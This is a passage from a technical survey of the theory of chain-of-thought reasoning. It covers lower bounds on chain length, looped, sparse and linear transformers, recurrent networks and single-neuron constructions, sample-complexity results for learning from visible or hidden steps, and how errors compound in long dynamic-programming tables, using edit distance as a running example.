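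These constructions show how many tokens are enough. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that for some tasks the chain cannot be much shorter. Their bounds apply to transformers with unique hard attention, in which each head reads exactly one position, and with a number of layers and heads that stays fixed as the input grows. The width, position encodings and feed-forward layers can be anything. The bounds do not depend on unproved conjectures about circuits.

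| Task | Every chain needs at least | A chain that works |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | N |
| Middle binary digit of the product of two N-digit numbers | N | N log N |
| Median of N numbers | N | N |
| Whether a path connects two points in a network of V points and E one-way links | E log V, for some networks | E log V |

The entries again leave out constant factors. The multiplication chain uses the Fourier transform to compute the whole product, while the method taught in schools takes about N² steps.

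The proof counts how many input letters one must fix to determine the answer. For the AND of many bits, fixing one bit to 0 is enough. In a transformer with unique hard attention, fixing a well-chosen small share of the letters can make the heads attend to those letters instead of most of the others. Amiri and colleagues prove that a suitable choice exists by showing that a random one works with nonzero probability. With that choice, each number in the network depends on only a few of the remaining letters, however long the input is.

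Fixing those few letters settles the first token of the chain, fixing a few more settles the second, and so on. If each token takes 20 letters to settle, a chain of ten tokens takes 200, which leaves 800 letters free in an input of 1,000. So if the chain is much shorter than the input, one can settle the answer while most of the letters are still free. This is impossible for parity, because changing any free bit changes the answer.

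Amiri and colleagues do not discuss edit distance, but their general theorem applies to it. If 1% of the letters in two strings of n letters each are fixed, the rest can still make the strings almost identical or almost completely different, so the fixed letters do not determine the distance. Under unique hard attention, a chain of thought for edit distance must therefore have a length at least proportional to n. This lower bound is far below n², the number of cells in the dynamic programming table.

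The bounds do not hold for all kinds of attention. A fixed-depth softmax transformer can compute parity with no chain, although models do not learn this solution in training. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether models with another type of attention can learn to use chains shorter than linear. Their experiments suggest that trained models can shorten a chain by a constant factor. On parity with up to 500 bits, models still succeeded when the chain recorded only every second or third running result, but generally not when it skipped more.

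### Writing steps out or repeating layers

A looped transformer instead gets its extra serial steps by applying the same block of layers repeatedly to all positions before it outputs anything. Intermediate results therefore stay inside the network as vectors.

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, compare the two methods by representing a computation as a graph in which each calculation points to those that use its result. Under assumptions similar to those of the DP theorem, a chain of thought needs a number of steps proportional to the graph's size (the number of calculations). A looped transformer needs a number of loops proportional to the graph's depth (the length of its longest path).

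In an edit-distance table, the cells with the same value of j + k form a diagonal. Cells (1, 2) and (2, 1), for example, both lie on diagonal 3. Each cell depends only on cells from the previous two diagonals, so a network can compute a whole diagonal at once. Two strings of n letters give (n + 1)² cells but only 2n + 1 diagonals:

| Letters in each string | Cells to write | Diagonals to compute |
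|---|---|---|
| 20 | 441 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 1,002,001 | 2,001 |

A looped network also needs somewhere to keep intermediate results. Xu and Sato's looped construction needs a larger network as the graph grows, whereas their chain of thought needs one only if the individual calculations become harder. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) instead add filler tokens to the input, which give the network extra positions to work in, such as one for each cell of a table. With polynomially many filler tokens and log precision, a transformer that loops about log n times can solve exactly the problems in TC1, the class solvable by threshold circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth. The result holds for both softmax and averaging hard attention, and making the network wider does not let it solve more problems.

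Edit distance is in TC1 by the path-joining algorithm described earlier, so the number of loops can fall from about 2n to about log n. A chain of thought of about log n tokens can solve only problems in TC0, so it cannot compute edit distance unless edit distance is in TC0.

A looped transformer can use fewer rounds than a chain of thought uses steps and still do more computation. With one position per cell, it would update all 441 positions in each of 41 rounds, or 18,081 updates in total, while a chain of thought processes each cell once. Xu and Sato argue that comparing rounds with steps is still fair in terms of waiting time, because generating a token leaves much of a modern chip idle while it fetches stored data, and a loop uses the chip more fully.

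In Xu and Sato's experiments on edit distance, a looped model reached 57.3% accuracy with two loops and 90.7% with eight. Models with a chain of thought reached 76.5% with eight steps and 94.8% with 64. These chains were much shorter than a full table, so the models were trained either on selected steps or by gradually removing steps. The results therefore compare two ways of using a limited number of steps and do not test the construction that writes out every cell.

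Chain of thought still has one theoretical advantage over looped transformers, because it can choose tokens at random. This lets it run randomised algorithms that estimate how many solutions a problem has. Xu and Sato prove that looped transformers cannot match this with polynomially many loops, assuming that some of these estimates have no efficient deterministic algorithm. Random choices are unnecessary for filling in an ordinary DP table, where every cell has one correct value.

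A model can also combine looping with chain of thought. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) constructs a transformer that loops L times for each token it writes. Each loop carries out one step of a simulated machine, so one token replaces L tokens of the unlooped version, and the context window shrinks by a factor of L. The simulated machine stores its data in queues, which it reads at the front and extends at the back. The next symbol it needs is therefore always a fixed distance back in the chain, and the network can find it without large or precise numbers.

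Under the theorem, L can grow only in proportion to the extra steps a queue machine takes to imitate a Turing machine. At best, this reduces the chain to about one token per Turing-machine step, which for edit distance is still about n² tokens. The construction also assumes that the network's stored data already contains the input in the right arrangement, and Zhou and Lu do not prove that reading a prompt normally would produce it.

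In such a model, the number of visible tokens no longer shows how many serial steps the network has carried out. Zhou and Lu also expect, but have not tested, that large values of L would make training harder, because the training text would contain only every L-th step and nothing would directly teach the model the steps in between.

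## Models without full attention, down to a single neuron

A transformer with chain of thought relies on a loop, which feeds each output back in as input, and on attention, which can fetch any earlier token. We can test how much each contributes by keeping the loop and weakening the attention. Weaker attention is also of practical interest because each new token in a standard transformer attends to all the earlier ones, so a sequence of L tokens takes about L² lookups, which many newer designs try to avoid.

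### Sparse and linear attention

Yang, Ackermann and colleagues (2024), in *Do Efficient Transformers Really Save Computation?*, analysed two such designs on the DP problems that Feng and colleagues had defined. (The lead author, Kai Yang, is not the Yang of *The Transformer Cookbook*.)

A sparse transformer restricts which tokens each position can attend to. It divides a sequence of L tokens into blocks of about √L tokens. Each position attends to roughly the last √L tokens, plus the final token or two of every earlier block. In a sequence of 10,000 tokens, that is about 200 tokens instead of up to 10,000.

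A linear transformer replaces the exponential in softmax attention with the product φ(q)·φ(k) for a query q and a key k, where φ is a simple fixed function. The network can then add each token's key and value to a running total for later queries to use, instead of keeping the tokens separately. For a network of width D, this total is about D² numbers per layer, however many tokens it includes.

Both designs can solve every DP problem that the original theorem covers, with a fixed number of layers and heads. But Yang and colleagues' constructions need a width D that grows with √L, which cancels the saving in computation. A linear transformer does about D² operations per token, so with D = √L it does about L² in total, the same as a standard transformer of fixed width.

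A counting argument shows that D must grow with the input length. Once a linear transformer has read the problem, everything it writes depends on its running totals, so if two inputs leave the same totals, it writes the same table for both. The theorem assumes that different inputs always give different tables, so they must also leave different totals. There are exponentially many inputs of n letters, so the totals must hold at least about n bits, and D must be at least about √(n/log n). A sparse transformer is limited by the small number of input positions that remain visible while it writes the chain. The theorem also assumes that the chain's length is proportional to the input's, so the bound is roughly √L for both designs.

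Edit distance satisfies neither assumption. Swapping every "a" for a "b" and every "b" for an "a" leaves the table unchanged, and the table has about n² cells. The counting still works for a linear transformer because edit distance has exponentially many different tables, but it gives a width of only about √n, the fourth root of the chain's length.

The penalty shrinks when each step depends only on recent ones. Yang and colleagues call a DP problem m-local if each output entry depends only on the m entries before it. A sparse transformer with blocks of about m tokens can solve such a problem with a fixed width and about m × L lookups. They prove that a linear transformer needs a width of at least about √m when m is proportional to the input length, but whether that width is enough remains open.

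In the edit-distance table for two 20-letter strings, a row has 21 cells, so no cell depends on an answer more than 22 places back. For two 1,000-letter strings, m × L is on the order of a billion and L² is about a trillion. But each cell also depends on two input letters, which may be far behind it. To satisfy the definition strictly, the chain could repeat both strings in every row, making it about three times as long. The longest increasing subsequence is not local, because an answer near the end of the list can depend on one near the beginning.

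In arithmetic, the chain of thought rewrites the expression after each operation, as in 2 × (1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12 ÷ 4 = 3, so each expression depends only on the one before it. A sparse transformer with five layers, five heads per layer and a fixed width can generate this chain, but a linear transformer needs a width of at least about the fourth root of L.

Yang and colleagues then trained all three kinds of transformer on arithmetic, edit distance and the longest increasing subsequence, with chains of up to about 500 tokens. Standard transformers with a width of 128 or 256 handled every problem size. The sparse and linear ones usually needed more width, and the amount grew with problem size, most clearly for the longest increasing subsequence. Given enough width, all of them approached 100% accuracy except the sparse transformer on the longest increasing subsequence, where accuracy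 was still rising with width. When the researchers made the edit-distance task more local, the sparse and linear transformers needed less width.

On arithmetic, they also measured the least computation each model needed to reach 90% accuracy. The sparse model needed about 4 times as much as the standard one, and the linear model about 16 times as much, at all four chain lengths from 87 to 505 tokens. From 221 tokens upwards, the standard model's computation also grew only in proportion to length, so its quadratic term was still negligible. These chains were therefore too short to show how much computation more efficient attention would save on long ones.

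### Recurrent networks

A linear transformer is a kind of recurrent network, which reads tokens one at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. Feng and colleagues apply the same counting argument to recurrent networks in general, and show that they must grow with the problem to write the chains for arithmetic and linear equations, which a transformer of fixed size can write. The first rewritten line of the arithmetic chain repeats nearly the whole expression, so it has exponentially many possible versions. What the network writes depends only on its memory after reading the expression, which holds a number of values proportional to its hidden dimension D, with about log n bits each. To write every possible first line correctly, D must be at least proportional to n/log n. A system of n linear equations in n unknowns has about n² coefficients, so D must be at least proportional to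 n²/log n.

This bound is about copying rather than arithmetic. A recurrent network with fixed memory can evaluate a bracket-free expression as it reads, by keeping a running total and the current product, but it cannot write out the steps in this format.

With edit distance, the network needs at least n bits of memory before the chain begins, whatever the format. It has to read the whole first string before it sees the second. Suppose two different first strings left its memory in the same state, and the second string then matched one of them. The network would write the same chain and the same answer in both cases, but the correct distance would be 0 in one and more than 0 in the other. Each possible first string must therefore leave the memory in a different state.

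Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, prove limits of this kind for a wide range of recurrent networks, whatever chain of thought the networks write. The limits apply to looking up the value for a given key, and also to deciding whether a graph is a tree (connected, with no loops), which does not look like a lookup task. Chain of thought makes recurrent networks stronger, under a standard assumption about complexity classes, but they remain much weaker than transformers.

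Adding a single transformer layer after the recurrent layers is enough for the network to solve every problem in P with a chain of thought. The recurrent layers carry out each local step, and the transformer layer uses attention to retrieve the information that step requires.

Wen and colleagues also trained small networks on the tree task, with graphs of 16, 32 and 64 nodes. They compared the Llama 2 architecture, a transformer, with Mamba, a recurrent design whose computation per token does not grow with the length of the text. Neither could do the task without a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, Mamba's accuracy fell quickly as the graphs grew. When the models could also use search queries to retrieve parts of the input, all of them had almost perfect accuracy.

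Mamba also multiplies its memory by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 at every step, so older entries fade. *Exploring the Limitations of Mamba in COPY and CoT Reasoning* (Ren, Li and Liu, 2024) gives a condition under which a Mamba layer of fixed size can still copy an old entry accurately. The query must match that entry strongly enough to offset the fading, and the required strength grows exponentially with the distance over which the relevant entries are spread. With a factor of 0.9 and a distance of 100, the required strength is about 34,000. For softmax attention, it grows only with the logarithm of the distance. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it does not prove that Mamba must fail.

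If Mamba's size grows in proportion to the sequence length, it can copy any entry exactly, but each token then takes as much computation as in a standard transformer. Ren and colleagues conclude that Mamba saves no computation on arbitrary DP problems but can save some on local ones. Yang and colleagues reached the same conclusion for sparse and linear transformers.

### Linear predictors with new weights at each step

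*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) studies linear next-token predictors, which have no attention. Such a predictor scores each possible next token with a weighted sum over the earlier tokens and writes the token with the highest score. If the only tokens are 0 and 1, it writes 1 whenever a weighted sum of the earlier bits reaches a threshold.

A single step of this kind cannot compute even the parity of two bits. But picking the highest score is a non-linear operation, and a chain applies it repeatedly. Take seven bits, and let c be the number of 1s among them. Three tokens are enough to find the parity:

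- t₁ is 1 if c ≥ 4;
- t₂ is 1 if c − 4t₁ ≥ 2;
- t₃ is 1 if c − 4t₁ − 2t₂ ≥ 1.

The tokens are the binary digits of c, the number of 1s in the input, and the last digit is the parity. If five of the bits are 1, the chain is 1, 0, 1, and the final 1 means "odd". The same method handles 1,000 bits in ten tokens. Amiri and colleagues' lower bound of one token per bit does not apply, because each step adds up all the bits at once.

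Each step acts as one gate of a threshold circuit, so a chain of T tokens can evaluate any threshold circuit with T gates. Circuits of polynomial size can carry out any polynomial-time computation on inputs of a given length. Linear predictors with chain of thought can therefore compute every function that a computer can compute efficiently, including the answer to any DP problem with an efficient algorithm.

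However, Malach's definition allows different weights at each step, and the parity chain relies on this because its three steps have different thresholds. Such a predictor is a circuit whose gates are computed one at a time, each with its own weights. It passes data from one step to the next, as a language model does, but a language model uses the same weights at every step.

Separate weights make training easy to analyse. The training data contain the correct earlier tokens, so learning each step is an ordinary linear classification problem, for which efficient methods exist. However, the data must include every intermediate token. Malach calls the number of these tokens the length complexity of a task, and shows that it can be reduced by making each step harder to learn. Suppose the task is to find the parity of an unknown subset of n bits, and each step may take the parity of up to k earlier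 bits. The chain then needs about n/k tokens, but the time that gradient-based methods need to learn a step grows roughly as (n/k)^k. For n = 100, raising k from 2 to 5 shortens the chain from about 50 tokens to about 20, but increases (n/k)^k from 2,500 to 3.2 million.

Malach also tested a slightly richer network without attention, an MLP with 775 million parameters, on multiplying two four-digit numbers. Its chain of thought splits each number into digits, writes out all sixteen products of digit pairs with their place values, and adds them up. After 17 hours of training on one GPU, the network got 96.9% of 1,000 unseen problems exactly right. Goat, a transformer with 7 billion parameters that other researchers had trained on arithmetic with fewer intermediate steps, had the same accuracy.

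The format of the chain explains how an MLP can do this. Nearly all its parameters are in one layer, which has separate weights for every pair of positions in a window of 307 tokens. Malach padded numbers with zeros so that all the sequences had the same length, and gave each digit multiplication, such as 3×5, its own token. Each digit the network needs is therefore always in the same place, so fixed weights can select it. GPT-4 scored 5.3% on the same task, but it had not been trained on these chains, so its score is little evidence about architecture. A transformer with 70 million parameters that was trained on them got 72% of digits right, compared with 99.5% for the MLP, but the transformer was also much smaller.

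### One neuron for every step

In *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026) use a single neuron as the predictor and require the same weights at every step. The neuron multiplies the tokens so far by these weights, adds up the results, applies an activation function, and appends the output to the sequence as the next token. An earlier construction by Joshi and colleagues (2025) also reused one neuron, but its size and number of steps grew exponentially with the depth of the circuit.

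The new theorem removes the dependence on depth. For any circuit with s gates and n inputs, there is a neuron with O(ns + s²) weights that computes the circuit's output in O(s²) steps. The neuron and the gates use the same activation function.

The difficulty is that each weight applies to a fixed distance, so one weight always multiplies the latest token, another the token before it, and so on. In the parity chain, the second gate multiplies t₁ by −4, and the third multiplies t₂ by −2 and t₁ by −4. If the neuron writes the three gates at steps 1, 2 and 3, then t₁ is one place back at step 2 and t₂ is one place back at step 3, so the weight for distance 1 would have to be both −4 and −2.

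Writing the gates at steps 1, 2 and 4 solves the problem:

| Step | Token | Earlier gates it uses | Value if five of the seven bits are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t₁ | none | 1 |
| 2 | t₂ | t₁, 1 place back, weight −4 | 0 |
| 3 | filler | none | 0 |
| 4 | t₃ | t₂, 2 places back, weight −2; t₁, 3 places back, weight −4 | 1 |

The distances 1, 2 and 3 now occur once each, so each can have its own weight. The numbers 1, 2 and 4 form a Sidon set, a set of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Equivalently, all the differences between its members are distinct. The set {1, 2, 3} is not a Sidon set because 1 + 3 = 2 + 2.

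Larger circuits need larger Sidon sets, and Magen and colleagues use a construction that Erdős and Turán published in 1941. For an odd prime p, the set contains the number 2px + (x² mod p) + 1 for each x from 0 to p − 1. For p = 5 this gives 1, 12, 25, 35 and 42, whose ten pairwise differences are all distinct. The construction works because the sum of two members determines both the sum of their x values and the sum of the squares modulo p, which together determine the pair. The largest member grows with the square of the number of members, so the chain needs O(s²) steps.

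The inputs also move one place further back with each new token, so every combination of an input and a gate needs its own distance. A feature map spaces the input values out with zeros to make this possible. In a circuit with two inputs and two gates, for example, the Sidon set {1, 2, 5, 7} can supply places 1 and 2 for the inputs and steps 5 and 7 for the gates. Adding each place to each step gives 6, 7, 8 and 9, which are all different, so no two input weights fall at the same distance.

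The feature map also inserts a single 1, which is multiplied by a different weight at each step. At a gate's step, this weight supplies the gate's threshold or bias. At a filler step, it is so negative that the neuron outputs 0. The map depends only on n and s, and it only copies the inputs and inserts constants, so it does none of the computation itself.

### Which activation functions work

Because of the filler steps, the theorem's exact simulation requires an activation function that equals zero below some point and is bounded on every bounded interval. Threshold and ReLU functions meet these conditions. With a threshold function, every token is 0 or 1, while a ReLU neuron outputs real numbers.

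GeLU, sigmoid and SiLU (also called Swish) approach zero as the input becomes more negative, but never settle at exactly zero. With such functions, the neuron can approximate the circuit as closely as necessary if the function has no jumps or infinitely steep slopes. A function such as tanh, which approaches −1, meets neither set of conditions.

In the approximate version, each filler token adds a small error to later steps. The proof allows for this error growing by a constant factor at each step, so it makes the added error exponentially small in the number of steps. It also assumes exact real arithmetic. The DP theorem for transformers is stronger here because it needs only log precision.

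ReLU circuits still need more gates than GeLU circuits to multiply varying numbers, so the neurons that imitate them are also larger.

### Why the chain is so long

A Turing machine that runs for t steps corresponds to a circuit with about t log t gates, so the neuron needs about t² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer needs only t steps, and its weights, unlike the neuron's, do not depend on the input length.

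Magen and colleagues prove that quadratic growth in the number of steps is unavoidable for simulations in which the neuron writes every gate's value and later gates read it directly. In a circuit that is a single path of L gates, with a different weight on each connection, every pair of connected gates must be a different distance apart. The L − 1 distances therefore add up to at least 1 + 2 + … + (L − 1), or L(L − 1)/2, which is at least 4,950 steps for 100 gates.

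This argument depends on the weights being different. Every cell in an edit-distance table uses the same transition function and so the same few weights. This suggests that a neuron designed for that table could reuse distances and finish sooner. Magen and colleagues leave open whether structured circuits allow shorter chains.

### Learning the neuron from its chain

If the training data contain the complete chain, linear programming can find the neuron's weights in polynomial time, because each token in the chain gives a linear condition on them. With a threshold function, the condition is that a weighted sum of the earlier tokens is at least zero or below zero, depending on the token. With ReLU, a positive token gives a linear equation and a zero gives a linear inequality. Magen and colleagues combine this with known results on generalisation to show that polynomially many chains are enough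 to predict the answers to new inputs with high probability.

If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn threshold neurons of this kind from inputs and final answers alone, without the intermediate tokens. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them.

The researchers tried the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. They trained a conventional image network with 4,096 ReLU units, which reached 72.15% accuracy on the test images. Then they recorded the values of all its units on 4,000 images and trained a single neuron to reproduce these values in sequence. Training the neuron took about five minutes on one GPU. Over five runs, its average accuracy was 72.11%, and it agreed with the original network on 99.5% of the test images.

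The neuron received the original network's layout, including which units connect and which connections share a weight, so it had to recover only the values of the weights rather than discover how to recognise images. Ten of its steps left out the ReLU so that class scores could be negative. By the Sidon formula, the full chain would have about 135 million steps, but only 4,106 of them compute anything, and the program skipped the rest. The experiment shows that complete intermediate values make the weights easy to recover, but it doesn't show whether a neuron could find such a chain by itself.

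### What attention adds

The single neuron shows that the loop can supply all the serial computation that a problem in P requires. Without attention, however, the predictor has to grow with the computation. If each cell of a DP table takes a fixed number of gates, the general constructions scale as follows for a table of L cells:

| Predictor | Number of weights | Length of chain |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with full attention | fixed | L |
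| Sparse or linear transformer | L | L |
| Linear predictor with new weights at each step | L² | L |
| Single reused neuron | L² | L² |

To find the edit distance between two 20-letter strings, for example, a ReLU circuit can compute each inner cell with seven units: four to compare the letters, two for the minimums and one to hold the answer. The 400 inner cells take 2,800 units, which the Sidon construction spreads over about 63 million steps, with at least as many weights. The DP transformer writes 441 cells. Doubling the length of both strings makes the neuron's chain about 16 times as long and the transformer's about 4 times as long, without changing the transformer's width.

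The difference comes from how each predictor finds earlier results. The neuron has a separate weight for each distance, so it needs more weights when useful results lie further back. A transformer computes a query from the current state, and the same few weights can produce the query for cell (1, 0) or cell (900, 899). The position it attends to can also depend on the data, as the knapsack problem requires. A neuron that imitates a circuit has to write out all the extra gates the circuit needs for such a lookup.

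A fixed-width transformer with full attention stores a vector for every earlier token, so its memory grows with L even though the number of weights to train does not. Its total computation is about L², the same as that of a linear transformer wide enough to solve the general problem.

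## Proofs about learning from worked steps

In the constructions above, someone who already knows the algorithm chooses the weights, whereas training has to find them from examples alone. Many other weight settings may fit the examples but fail on new ones, and a search that starts from small random weights may never reach the setting in the proof, as happens with parity. A proof about learning therefore has to specify what the examples contain, how many the learner needs, and how long it takes to find weights that fit them.

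### Visible and hidden steps

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, study a learner that must choose one predictor from a known class of next-token predictors. A predictor in this class generated the training data by running for T steps on each problem, and the last token it produced is the answer. The training examples show either the whole chain or only the problem and the answer. In both cases, the learner must correctly answer new problems from the same source.

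Suppose the class contains F predictors. One that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of problems fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. The probability that any such predictor fits them all is at most F(1 − ε)^m, which becomes tiny once m is well above (ln F)/ε. Joshi and colleagues show that

m = (2/ε) · (ln F + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough, where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. The length T does not appear, because running a predictor for longer does not add any predictors to choose from. If each step could use a different predictor, as in Malach's model, there would be F^T combinations, and ln F would become T ln F.

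For example, a Turing machine with S states and three tape symbols needs a rule for each of 3S combinations of state and symbol. If it can write two of the symbols and has three possible moves, each rule specifies one of 6S actions, so there are (6S)^(3S) possible machines. With 100 states, the logarithm of this number is about 1,900. For ε = δ = 0.01, about 385,000 examples are enough, however long the machine runs. With a separate set of rules for each of 1,000 steps, the formula gives about 384 million.

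Joshi and colleagues construct a class of predictors that can run such machines, and show that attention is a natural way to implement it. The amount of data needed depends on the length of the program, not on its running time. A program that fills in a DP table is the same length for small and large tables, so a larger table does not by itself make the program harder to learn. But the formula gives large numbers for realistic networks, such as about 2.2 billion examples for a transformer with a million 16-bit weights.

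The argument above works even if the steps are hidden. Visible steps make a difference when the class is infinite, as it is for networks with real-valued weights. The size of such a class is usually measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which its predictors can produce every pattern of yes-or-no outputs. For predictors that write bits, the data needed grows at most in proportion to the VC dimension times log T when the steps are visible, and the VC dimension times T when they are hidden.

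The difference comes from how many partial chains the learner has to consider. When the steps are visible, m chains contain mT partial chains, and the learner knows what the predictor wrote after each. When the steps are hidden, each problem could have led to any of about 2^T partial chains. The bounds depend on the logarithm of these numbers, so they grow with log T for visible steps and with T for hidden ones. Joshi and colleagues also prove that some classes need an amount of data proportional to T when the steps are hidden.

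Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) removed the remaining log T in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*. They proved that when the steps are visible, the amount of data needed does not depend on T for any class of finite VC dimension, although their bound has a larger constant. When the steps are hidden, they found that the data needed can grow with T at almost any rate between constant and linear, such as √T, depending on the class. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also removes the dependence on length when the learner receives problems one at a time and tries to limit its mistakes.

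Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, then found the best possible bound on the number of examples needed. Learning to get an entire chain right takes no more examples, up to a constant factor, than learning to predict a single token, even though one wrong token makes the whole chain count as wrong. However, Li's method has to build an enormous graph of possible chains for every new problem.

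In *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026) achieve the same rate for binary tokens with a much simpler method. They train several predictors on random resamples of the data and take a majority vote on each token. For 1,000 tokens and δ = 0.01, 18 predictors are enough. A single predictor that fits all the training chains can still need the extra factor of log T, because it has to be right at every step. With voting, only most of the predictors have to be right at each step, so different ones can be wrong at different steps.

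### When hidden steps make learning infeasible

Even with enough data, a learner may be unable to find a suitable predictor in reasonable time. When the steps are visible, each token of a chain is a separate training example for the next-token rule. For example, a thousand chains for the edit distance between two 20-letter strings contain 441,000 worked cells. If an efficient method can fit the rule to single steps, it also works for chains.

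Joshi and colleagues show how much visible steps help in learning a single threshold neuron that reads the last d bits. Linear programming can find the neuron's weights from visible steps, as it can for Magen and colleagues' neurons. When the steps are hidden, about d² examples still contain enough information, but no polynomial-time method can learn such neurons if constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn. The hardness of learning those circuits follows from several standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the difficulty of inverting RSA encryption.

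The proof uses Joshi and colleagues' construction of a reused neuron that imitates a circuit. For circuits of a fixed depth, the neuron and its chain are only polynomially larger than the circuit. A method that learned the neuron from final answers would therefore learn the circuit from its inputs and outputs, which the assumption rules out.

The theorem rules out a general method that efficiently recovers every hidden chain in the class from its answers. Edit distance could still be learned from answers alone, because a method designed for that one task could have the algorithm built in.

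### Gradient training on graph search

The results so far assume a learner that can find a predictor that fits the data. But transformers learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove that gradient descent works for one algorithm, depth-first search, and provide proofs written in Lean, a proof checker.

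The task is to find a path from one node to another in a graph with one-way links. The search moves to an unvisited linked node or, if there is none, goes back to the node it came from. With links 1→2, 1→3 and 3→4, a search from 1 to 4 can produce the chain 1, 2, 1, 3, 4. Node 2 is a dead end, so the search returns to 1 and then moves to 3.

The transformer has two layers. The first copies information from each token to the next, so that the token for the end of a link also contains the link's start. The second layer has two attention heads. The first head gives a high score to the nodes that the current node links to, and cancels the score of any that already appear in the chain. The second head gives a lower score to the node from which the search first reached the current node. The model therefore moves to a linked node that isn't yet in the chain if there is one, and otherwise goes back.

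Training adjusts only four N × N matrices, which determine where the second layer's heads attend, where N is the number of nodes. The whole first layer stays fixed, as do the matrices that determine what the second layer's heads write. The attention is linear, without a softmax. The training data all come from one simple graph, a short path to a node that branches into several dead ends, with the nodes renumbered in every possible way. The target is unreachable, so the model is trained on only part of a failed search.

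The proof also assumes that in each starting weight matrix, the diagonal entries all equal one another, as do the off-diagonal entries. Because node numbers are interchangeable in the training data, training preserves this pattern, and the problem reduces to tracking eight numbers. The entries must start small, and in two of the matrices the diagonal entries must start larger than the rest. If all the entries start out equal, the head for going back may never become active.

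Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that the model learns to search any network with N nodes, including networks with cycles, which the training data lack. It can do this because the trained weights depend only on whether two node numbers match. The score for moving forward grows twice as fast as the score for going back, so the right move scores highest in both situations. The worst-case loss falls at least as fast as t^(−(N−1)/N), where t is the training time. For 16 nodes, training ten times as long reduces this bound by a factor of about 8.7.

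Ma and Sojoudi tested a 16-node model on 64,325 situations from 300 random networks. It eventually chose a valid move in all of them. The last situations it learned were those in which a node also linked back to the node the search had come from.

Depth-first search and DP both build a chain by repeatedly applying one rule that looks up earlier entries by name. A recursive program for edit distance performs a depth-first search of the table, following each cell to the cells it depends on. But a DP program also has to calculate an answer for each cell, while a search only has to record where it has been. The theorem covers the lookups, but the training it analyses does not involve learning to add costs or take a minimum. It also fixes N, so it does not cover networks larger than those in training.

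### One wrong cell in a long table

A chain that is almost always right at each step can still often be wrong somewhere. If each cell of a table is right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, a table of 1,000 cells is fully correct with probability

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

The probability of getting the whole table right is 64% for the 441 cells of the 20-letter example and 0.6% for the 5,050 states of the longest increasing subsequence of 100 numbers. To get 99% of 1,000-cell tables fully right, a model could make only about one error in 100,000 cells.

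This calculation need not contradict Li's result that whole chains need no more examples than single tokens, because it keeps the accuracy per cell fixed. Longer training chains contain more worked cells, from which a learner can learn the rule more accurately. A learned rule's errors are also unlikely to be independent. If one table in 100 has 100 wrong cells and the rest have none, the accuracy per cell is still 0.999, but 99% of the tables are correct.

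The calculation also leaves out what happens after an error. In *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) analyse this by treating a chain as a series of questions and answers. For 7 × 26, for example, the questions are 7 × 2, 10 × 14, 7 × 6 and 140 + 42. A fixed rule builds each question from the earlier questions and answers, and the model answers it.

The growth of errors depends on two numbers. If a question changes by x, the model's answer changes by at most φx. If the earlier questions and answers each change by at most x, the next question changes by at most δx (this δ is unrelated to the probability of failure above). Suppose the model's answer to any question is within a distance d of the correct one. After K questions, the loss from having followed the wrong chain is at most

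(λφδ/2) · α · d,

where λ measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the answers, and α is an amplification factor:

| Condition | How α grows with K | Example for K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| φδ < 1 and δ ≤ 1 | stays below 1/(1 − φδ) | φ = 0.9, δ = 1: about 10 |
| φδ = 1 and φ ≥ 1 | linearly, as K − 1 | φ = 1, δ = 1: 99 |
| φδ > 1 and φ ≥ 1 | exponentially | φ = 1.1, δ = 1: about 125,000 |
| φ < 1 and δ > 1 | exponentially, even if φδ < 1 | φ = 0.5, δ = 1.5: about 2 × 10^17 |

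The result in the last row is possible because a question can depend directly on an earlier question. An error can then grow by a factor of δ at every step without passing through the model's answers, which would shrink it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss, the model and the rule for building questions must all be stable. If any one of them is not, the loss can reach its maximum even when the model is extremely close to correct on every question. A tiny error can push the chain across a discontinuity, making the next question completely different.

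Their bound is the best possible in general, but it can far exceed the actual error in a particular table. In edit distance, each cell takes a minimum based on three earlier answers, so it passes on at most the largest of their errors. Applying the bound directly gives δ = 3 and exponential growth, because each cell uses three answers. But if each cell adds an error of up to 0.01, the final cost for two 20-letter strings is off by at most 0.4, and rounding it gives the right answer. Errors grow much faster in a table that counts routes across a grid, because each cell is the sum of two others. On a 20-by-20 grid, an error of 1 in the first cell changes the last by about 138 billion.

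The DP theorem avoids such growth by rounding every cell, but rounding does not help a model that occasionally writes a completely wrong number. Zhang and colleagues' bound does not help much either, because d is the largest error on any question, however rare. Their analysis also assumes that the model chooses tokens deterministically and that the rule for building questions is known.

### Inputs longer than any in training

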